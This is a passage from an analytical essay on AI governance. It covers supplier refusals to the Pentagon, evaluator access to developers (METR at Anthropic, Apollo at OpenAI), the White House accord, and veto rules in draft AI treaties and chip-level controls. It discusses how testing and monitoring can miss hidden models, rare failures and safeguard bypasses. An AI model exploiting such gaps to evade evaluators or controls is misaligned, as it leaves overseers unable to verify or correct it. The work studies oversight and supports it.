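The case for the government is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that commanders need to know before an operation whether their tools will work. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepted that a company may decline the government's business.

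This argument is strongest against a supplier that can intervene during an operation. It is weaker against limits that the supplier states in advance, because the government can then plan around them or buy from someone else. A requirement that uses be lawful also gives less protection than it appears to when courts have not ruled on a new kind of surveillance, or when secrecy keeps the people affected from challenging it.

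The case for letting a supplier refuse is that nobody should have to take part in something they judge unsafe or unlawful, and that a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A developer's technical knowledge supports its judgement about whether Claude can choose targets reliably, but gives it no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

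Even people who welcome a company's limits may not want to depend on them. Olivier Alais, a human rights fellow at Harvard, calls Anthropic's refusal a "single point of failure" because the protection lasts only as long as one company is willing to accept the consequences of refusing. He prefers binding common rules, which would also cover people outside the United States, whom Anthropic's surveillance limit does not protect.

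### When allies share one supplier

Suppose four allies use AI in a joint operation, and each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of refusing service in a given year. If all four allies use the same supplier, the chance that they all lose service is 5 per cent. If they each use a different supplier, and the suppliers decide independently, the chance that at least one ally loses service rises to about 19 per cent, but the chance that all four do falls to about one in 160,000.

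Separate suppliers are therefore better if other allies can fill in for a member that loses its system, while a shared supplier is better if the operation needs every member's system. Separate suppliers would not be fully independent, because several might object to the same use and American suppliers are all subject to the same government, as the June 2026 export order showed.

If suppliers must allow every lawful use, each ally can use a shared model for anything its own law permits. One ally might then use the model for a kind of surveillance that another prohibits at home, on data that both had contributed. The allies would have to agree on such limits among themselves, and each could refuse to share data until they did.

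If suppliers may set limits, a single company's terms bind every ally, including governments that had no part in negotiating them. Some of these governments might welcome limits that they had failed to persuade a stronger ally to accept. Others would face a veto from a company that their voters and courts could hardly influence.

A dispute between the supplier and one government can also affect the other parties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises businesses that work for the US government, inside or outside the country, to find out where they use Anthropic's products. A European defence company might have to remove Claude from a joint project with the Pentagon, even if its own government had no objection to Anthropic's terms.

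## Access for inspectors and model testers

Anthropic had little chance of finding out whether the Pentagon was following Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov. Other agreements have the same weakness if one party controls the evidence of its own compliance. That party can sign the agreement and then stop it from working by keeping inspectors out.

### How a refused inspection ends an agreement

Suppose developers A and B have agreed not to train a certain kind of dangerous model. Each gains 10 if both comply, but a developer that complies while the other cheats loses 30. Either can leave and receive 0. B should therefore stay only while it thinks the chance that A is cheating is below 25 per cent.

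B initially puts the chance that A is cheating at 20 per cent. A then refuses to let testing body T see its training records. Any cheating developer would certainly refuse, so B's new estimate depends on how often honest developers also refuse.

| Chance that an honest developer refuses | Chance that A is cheating, given that it refused |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 5% | 83% |

B leaves in all three cases, even the first, where A is probably honest. The agreement ends even though nobody has proved a breach and A may not have committed one. If honest developers had fewer reasons to refuse, more of them would admit inspectors, and refusing would be stronger evidence against the rest.

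A's refusal matters less if B has evidence that A does not control, such as purchase records or satellite images.

### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect sites and supervise the destruction of weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme. The Council kept an oil embargo in place until Iraq complied. In August 1991 it demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle that the inspectors chose.

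Iraq had accepted the ceasefire terms but obstructed inspectors from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team tried to photograph trucks carrying away uranium-enrichment equipment. In September guards held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. In July 1992 inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks, then left because of threats to their safety. A later team got in but found nothing important. Iraq could have removed the evidence by then, or there may never have been any.

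The inspectors still supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agents. Their best discovery came from foreign suppliers' records, which Iraq could not withhold. The records showed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month, it also admitted that it had put them into weapons.

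Later disputes were mostly about which categories of site inspectors could enter. Iraq declared eight "presidential sites" off limits, and in February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, agreed with Iraq that inspectors could enter them accompanied by diplomats. Iraq ended all cooperation in October, then backed down when the United States and Britain prepared to attack. In December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, the two countries bombed Iraq for four days, and no inspectors returned for almost four years.

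Iraq had complained that the inspectors were spying for the United States. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's obstruction had persuaded many governments that it was hiding weapons, but by 1998 it was also obstructing inspectors to protect Saddam's security arrangements and to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq was still armed.

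### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement, also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Iran applied the protocol as part of its 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021, but inspectors continued to visit its declared enrichment plants.

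Most of that access ended in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran suspended cooperation. A plan to restore inspections collapsed that autumn after European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions. More attacks followed in 2026. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said a June 2026 US-Iranian deal required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

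By November, Bushehr nuclear power station was the only Iranian site the IAEA had recently been able to inspect. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* describes a confidential IAEA report from that month about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025 but never let inspectors visit. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Its last estimate, also from June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the agency's usual measure of about 42 kilograms per bomb.

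Grossi told the agency's board that without information and access, the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to a Persian-language report on HeadTopics. This was not a finding that Iran had diverted any of it. The agency had also lost track of the stockpile for nearly 18 months. Even if Iran now reopened every site, inspectors would have to work out what had moved in the meantime, so granting access would not fully undo the damage from the refusal.

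Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied the following month that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim (Press TV, Iranian state media, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister said normal cooperation would require the state of war to end and the United States to fulfil its commitments.

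Iran has a serious reason to refuse inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, since an inspection would reveal what survived the bombing and where it is. A government secretly enriching uranium would give the same reason. Grossi has encouraged Iran to accept gradual technical steps instead of immediate full access. Small steps would reveal less to a possible attacker but leave the most worrying material unverified for longer.

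### What each level of access can establish

Model testers have a similar problem, and usually lack even the legal rights the IAEA has on paper. How much they can establish depends on which parts of a developer's evidence they can see.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | That a particular failure occurs | Rare failures, and abilities behind the safeguards |
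| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
| Internal records | What happened in training and internal use, and what the developer's own tests missed | Anything the developer did not record or share |
| Staff | Which records matter, and what employees worry about | Whatever the people interviewed do not know or will not say |
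| Weights | How the model works internally, and how it behaves after further training | How the developer trained it, and whether other models exist |

Testers can more easily prove a danger by querying a model than rule one out. If 3,000 typical requests produce no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A model that receives a million such requests a day could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them. Attackers also search for wordings that get past the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

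Internal records let a tester check the developer's reasoning as well as its model. METR, an American nonprofit that assesses frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, with access to some non-public material. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. METR could hardly have reached that finding through queries alone, because it concerned the argument more than the model's behaviour.

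Interviews are much less useful if the developer chooses who is interviewed. Suppose 50 employees work on a model and five of them know about a serious problem. If T interviews ten at random, it has about a 69 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five, but a developer choosing the ten could leave out all five.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that involved no company, while METR evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies. Testers can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models themselves, but they still need the developer's cooperation to see training records or a model it uses only internally.

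### Testing agreements with governments

In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, similar to those its predecessor reached with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The agreements cover testing before release, and the centre said that developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Microsoft also made an agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute in May 2026.

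Developers entered these agreements voluntarily, so one that disliked a test could decline to submit its next model. The testers' main remedy would be to disclose the refusal or ask a minister to act. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate private models independently or compel disclosure. That claim is too broad for the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access, and it leaves out the informal pressure that American officials could apply after the June export order.

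### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. The negotiations were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

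On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worried that its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic said it would generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment needed them.

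Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. The company can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

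The arrangement had its first big test on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

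Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is an improvement on METR's pilot with several developers early in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies in the pilot could withdraw at any point, and METR mentioned redactions explicitly only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. But readers of the November report still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see, much of which METR itself described as open to several interpretations.

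### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
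| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three excluded categories | Agreed models, data and records, which OpenAI can limit for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves employees in advance, and Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two public reports, with a special rule for what employees say |
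| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

In the four-month pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The paper calls this right an essential part of the pilot.

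The other agreements are even narrower. OpenAI limited METR's first assessment to a single large training run. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce has six weeks to study some of OpenAI's safety tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The article also says that checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments is not the main task of any of the four organisations.

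Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the assessments over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their claim.

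### One senator's objection

A law could take the decision about access away from developers. On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would give federal reviewers access to advanced models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. Warner would keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

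Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. Even if each of the 100 senators independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, a bill would have only a 37 per cent chance of passing this way, so the procedure works mainly for bills that no senator strongly opposes.

An objection blocks this fast route, but a committee can still consider the bill, and the Senate's leaders can still bring it to a vote. Opponents can then usually prolong the debate until 60 senators vote to end it, after which a simple majority can pass the bill. Cruz alone could therefore block the bill from passing that day, but to stop it on the ordinary route he would need help from other senators or from the leaders who control the timetable.

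Delay could still kill it, because bills that have not become law expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027 and must be reintroduced. Cruz also has influence over the slower route because he chairs the Commerce Committee, where he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a broader AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled and that any committee action would have to wait until after the November election. Democrats plan to propose independent testing again in January, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

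Another Republican, Rand Paul, objected in September to a bill from his party colleague John Kennedy that would require advanced AI models to have an emergency off switch. Paul argued that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. A News reported that Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. A narrower definition could address Paul's worry about scope, so his objection may have been an opening for negotiation. But a committee would also have suited a senator who wanted no bill.

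### The White House accord

On the day Cruz objected, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that they promised for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
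- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

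These dates make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but a company could meet them and still keep the auditor from learning much. The company chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not specify which records or employees the auditor can consult. It also does not require the auditor to publish anything or the company to delay a release during an audit. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but they fall short of what Altman promised.

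A signatory could ignore the whole accord without breaking the law. It would risk public criticism and a worse relationship with the White House, but the second risk depends on officials' priorities. If they cared more about speed than audits, a company might face few consequences for shutting its auditor out.

### Protecting secrets without blocking inspection

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and details of training methods could help rivals build dangerous models sooner. Good security at the testing organization reduces some of these risks. METR (2026) reports that its precautions include restricting most services to approved devices and letting researchers see only the test transcripts they have permission to view. These measures protect against theft and careless sharing, but an evaluator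 that later works with a competitor could still use what it learned.

Governments may object even more strongly. Chatham House says China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, though this is the institute's own assessment and it cites no offer that Beijing turned down. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, so the objection matters mostly for training records and models they keep private. The United States might be just as unwilling to let Chinese inspectors into an American developer's offices.

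Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads, whose design the owner cannot safely show an inspector. They have built devices that measure the radiation from a warhead in a closed container and display only whether it matches what the owner declared. Both sides have to trust the device, so each needs a chance to examine it beforehand.

Developer A and testing body T could use a comparable method:

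1. A computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and gives it to T. Changing even one number in the weights would change the fingerprint.
2. A loads the weights, and T loads its tests, onto a machine that both have examined. The machine releases only the scores, so T never sees the weights and A cannot train the model on the questions.
3. When A releases the model, the same kind of machine recomputes the fingerprint, which shows whether the released weights are the ones T tested.

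This would leave A with fewer honest reasons to refuse a test. In the earlier example, if the share of honest developers that refuse fell from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, B could draw a much firmer conclusion from a refusal. However, A would need a new fingerprint and perhaps a new test every time it updated the model, and T could not tell from the scores alone why a model had failed.

It also works only on models that A admits to having. An evaluator could confirm every fingerprint on A's list without learning that A had trained another model elsewhere. Finding that model would take other evidence, such as purchase records, statements from employees or monitoring of the chips. The IAEA has the same problem at Isfahan, where inspectors couldn't use even a perfect measuring device until Iran told them where to take it.

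## Veto rules in proposed AI treaties and chip controls

A treaty limiting AI development would need a way to change its limits as the technology advanced, and the rule for changing them would determine which governments had a veto. Two proposals from 2025, neither adopted by any government, set out such rules in detail. One is a draft treaty that gives vetoes to the United States and China. The other would build vetoes into AI chips, which would stop working unless named states kept signing the chips' rules.

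### The draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover runs as large as some that developers have already carried out.

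A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check training runs and propose changes to the technical rules. It would answer to an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The head of the technical body could immediately change some limits, including the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research, if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either government could end it by refusing to approve it. A MIRI blog post about states outside the agreement describes such changes as effective for 30 days unless the Council objects. This would let the Council cancel a change during the 30 days, which the draft does not clearly allow.

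The emergency power therefore gives the technical body a month at most, while a fixed limit gets weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued and one government blocked any tightening for two years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. The draft also bans research into better algorithms, which would slow this weakening if the ban worked.

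The United States and China would also have vetoes outside the Council. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run in the monitored range, in any member's territory, and either could refuse or require changes. A Chinese inspector could stop a French laboratory's run, but France could not stop a Chinese one.

The Council also approves challenge inspections of sites where a member suspects cheating. As the article on the Council is worded, approval needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre. The other country could still rely on its intelligence services. The draft also allows members to take "protective actions" against anyone credibly trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from sanctions to military strikes on AI hardware. If an inspection were blocked, a government could have to choose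 between trusting its rival and considering these much harsher measures.

### Why the United States and China get the vetoes

Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by citing the two countries' power. Most frontier development happens there, so an agreement would fail if either stayed out. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact binding only the two countries might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

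They also want few vetoes so that the Council can change the rules quickly. The Council can admit other states with enough leverage over AI, but according to veto player theory, each new member could make agreement harder. Members outside the Council can recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore their recommendations, and any amendments it adopts apply to all members.

These members would get access to supervised chips and safe AI services in return for accepting rules they cannot block. Some have more to bargain with than others. The Netherlands controls ASML's exports, so it would have an access veto without a voting veto, and could reasonably ask for a Council seat before agreeing to restrict the firm's sales. The draft suggests that Taiwan, home to TSMC, could pledge to follow the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

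### What happens when talks on ending the limits fail

Under the draft, the limits stay until the Council agrees to lift them, so a single Council member can keep them in force. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to agree on them. If they failed to do so, the treaty would end unless they agreed to extend it for two years.

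Finke wants all the parties to agree on the conditions because some governments will fear AI more than others, and unanimity keeps either group from imposing conditions the other finds too lax or too strict. But the expiry date favours the less worried group, because a government that wanted no limits could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for that date. If full agreement looks too unlikely, Finke's alternative is to name a smaller group of signatories whose consent is enough.

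The right to leave also affects these vetoes. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others could still act against it if it later tried to build superintelligence. This makes leaving unattractive, so a state that cannot get a rule changed has little choice but to accept it. If withdrawal were easy, that state could credibly threaten to leave unless the rule was changed.

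One state's departure can also end a treaty for everyone. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any party could end the whole agreement by giving notice. Japan did so in 1934, and the limits on warships lapsed two years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, stayed in force for its other members when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### Chips that accept only signed rules

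A state can break a treaty's limits if its chips will run any computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what goes in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The second processor could prove that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model. It could also enforce the limit by blocking forbidden computations.

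Petrie and colleagues think secure versions could take several years to develop. Current chip licences mostly control who can obtain a chip, but these rules would still apply after delivery, and whoever wrote them could change them.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider who those authors should be. In their basic design, the chips recognise the digital signatures of a few "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. The rules would change as follows:

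1. Every approver signs a new set of rules. Without all the signatures, the chips reject it.
2. The new rules carry an expiry date, for example three months later.
3. Before that date, the approvers either agree on another set or extend the old one, which takes only a majority.
4. If they do neither, the chips lock.

Expiry forces owners to install updates, since they could otherwise keep an older, looser set of rules indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that the approvers could fix faults quickly. Sahoo and colleagues, drawing on nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, argue that automatic consequences work better than discretionary penalties. Locking a chip is an automatic consequence, but it would punish owners who had followed every rule as well as those who had not.

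### If the approvers do not sign

If extensions also needed every signature, any approver could shut down the world's restricted chips by doing nothing for three months. This would be an extreme form of hold-up, because the others would already have spent heavily on the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which an approver secretly finds a way round the restrictions on its own chips. It could then disable everyone else's chips by withholding its signature, while its own kept running.

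If a majority can extend the old rules, no single state can make this threat. Requiring only one signature would make a shutdown even less likely, but it would also make cheating easier. A state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly sign an extension of the old ones and use it in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but helps groups extract concessions. With three approvers, any two could refuse an extension until the third met their demands.

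Chips could let outsiders verify which rules were installed on them, but an owner could claim that chips in a hidden data centre had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

A restrictive set of fallback rules would do less damage than a complete lock. Small clusters might still run anything, and large ones might run models that the approvers had already declared safe. If the main rules expired, a hospital could keep using an approved model, but a developer would have to stop training a new one. Threatening not to sign would then put heavy pressure on countries that develop AI but little on those that mainly use it.

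Aarne and Petrie think fallback rules would make states more willing to give up a veto over changes. But they doubt that major states would accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research, and they expect the fallback to be too difficult to build into early versions.

The approvers' signatures could also govern only research chips, with deployment chips always following the fallback rules. Any approver could then stop new development without interrupting existing services. Aarne and Petrie present this as a possible reason to welcome the veto, since AI research that might endanger everyone would continue only if all the major parties consented. This arrangement would probably strengthen approvers that do little AI research of their own, because they would lose the least from a halt.

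Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make advanced chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the second processor. Its partners' vetoes would weaken as it replaced its existing chips. A country that had to import its chips could not leave this way.

### Requiring four signatures out of five

The main alternative to unanimous approval is a k-of-n rule, under which a change needs *k* signatures out of *n*. Suppose the five parties from the earlier example each hold one key. Each would back a useful rule with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Under a four-of-five rule, the useful rule passes if all five sign or exactly one refuses:

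0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

| Signatures needed | Chance a useful rule passes | Chance a harmful rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Four of five | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Three of five | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Removing the single-party veto helps useful rules pass much more than it helps harmful ones. If useful and harmful proposals are equally common, requiring four of five parties to agree is better than requiring unanimity unless a harmful rule does more than about 11.6 times as much damage as a useful one does good. Lowering the requirement from four to three is worthwhile only if a harmful rule does less than about 0.55 times as much damage as a useful one does good. For rules that might allow a catastrophe, even unanimity could be worth the delays.

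Unanimity looks better if the parties can vote again whenever the rules expire. If each vote were independent of earlier ones, a useful rule would have a 93 per cent chance of passing within three attempts under unanimity. A harmful rule proposed every three months for five years would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing at least once under unanimity, and a 46 per cent chance if four of the five parties could approve it. In practice, a party that rejected a useful rule might well reject it again for the same reasons.

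The table also assumes that most parties dislike a harmful rule. But a rule might slow only the kind of chip that developer B uses. B would never sign it, while each of the other four parties might back it with probability 0.9. The rule would then pass with probability 0.66 if four of the five had to agree, and could never pass under unanimity.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states, fearing such collusion, to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, or two of the five here. They add that states might accept being outvoted if they were unsure who the target would be, but the United States and China have a fairly good idea of which rules would hurt them.

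### When a state would do better to race

A veto is worth little if the other members would rather leave the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model the choice to leave with two rival states that can either keep an agreement or defect and race for dominance. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. Otherwise, the first state to defect wins with probability *q*.

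Defecting first is therefore worth *W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* on average, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1:

*q* < 1 ÷ [*W* × (1 − *p*)]

With *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, a state should keep the agreement unless defecting first would give it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third here, no head start can justify defection, because *q* cannot exceed 1.

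They base *p* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They set *p* at 10 per cent because they expected a race without coordination to be riskier. They chose 1.5 for *W* by judgement, and acknowledge that it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount.

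Treating defeat by a rival as no better than extinction is harder to defend, and Aarne and Petrie accept that it is probably unrealistic. If *L* is the value of losing safely and *K* the value of a catastrophe, the condition becomes:

(1 − *p*) × [*qW* + (1 − *q*)*L*] + *pK* < 1

The table changes their assumptions and shows the highest chance of winning at which a state would still keep the agreement.

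| Assumptions | Highest *q* for a stable agreement |
|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie's values | 0.74 |
| Winning is worth 2 | 0.56 |
| Winning is worth 3 | 0.37 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Losing safely is worth 0.5 and a catastrophe −1 | 0.72 |
| The agreement is worth only 0.8 to this state | 0.59 |

If winning is worth 3, the agreement fails even when defecting first gives no advantage, because an even chance of victory is enough to make defecting worthwhile. But a state that thinks extinction is much worse than defeat should accept a worse agreement. The last row could describe a state that the others have outvoted under a k-of-n rule. Such a state is easier to tempt into leaving, which is a drawback of majority voting that the five-party calculation leaves out.

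The model also leaves out each state's fear that its rival will defect first. With Aarne and Petrie's values, the agreement should be stable if the first to defect has a 65 per cent chance of winning. Defecting is then worth 0.88, but keeping the agreement while the rival defects is worth only 0.47. A state that sees more than about a 23 per cent chance of its rival defecting first would do better to defect immediately, even though both states prefer the agreement.

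*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this fear in a model of two states choosing whether to race or pause. The model also distinguishes defeat from catastrophe and lets one state start ahead. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each does best to pause, whatever the other does. If they are less worried, they are most tempted to race when they are almost level. A state with a clear lead may prefer to pause, while the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

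An agreement is also harder to start when one state is ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join. But under their own main values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it, more than the agreement. It would join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if the trailing state offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

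Enforcing rules on the chips may make defection more attractive. Under monitoring alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can redirect its own chips immediately, so the cheater gains only a small lead. With enforced rules, a state that broke the restrictions on its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the dangers that led the states to sign it.

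### Weighted votes on the Intelsat model

Allies of unequal power have sometimes used weighted votes instead of giving every member a veto. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia did this when they formed Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so no vote could pass without its support.

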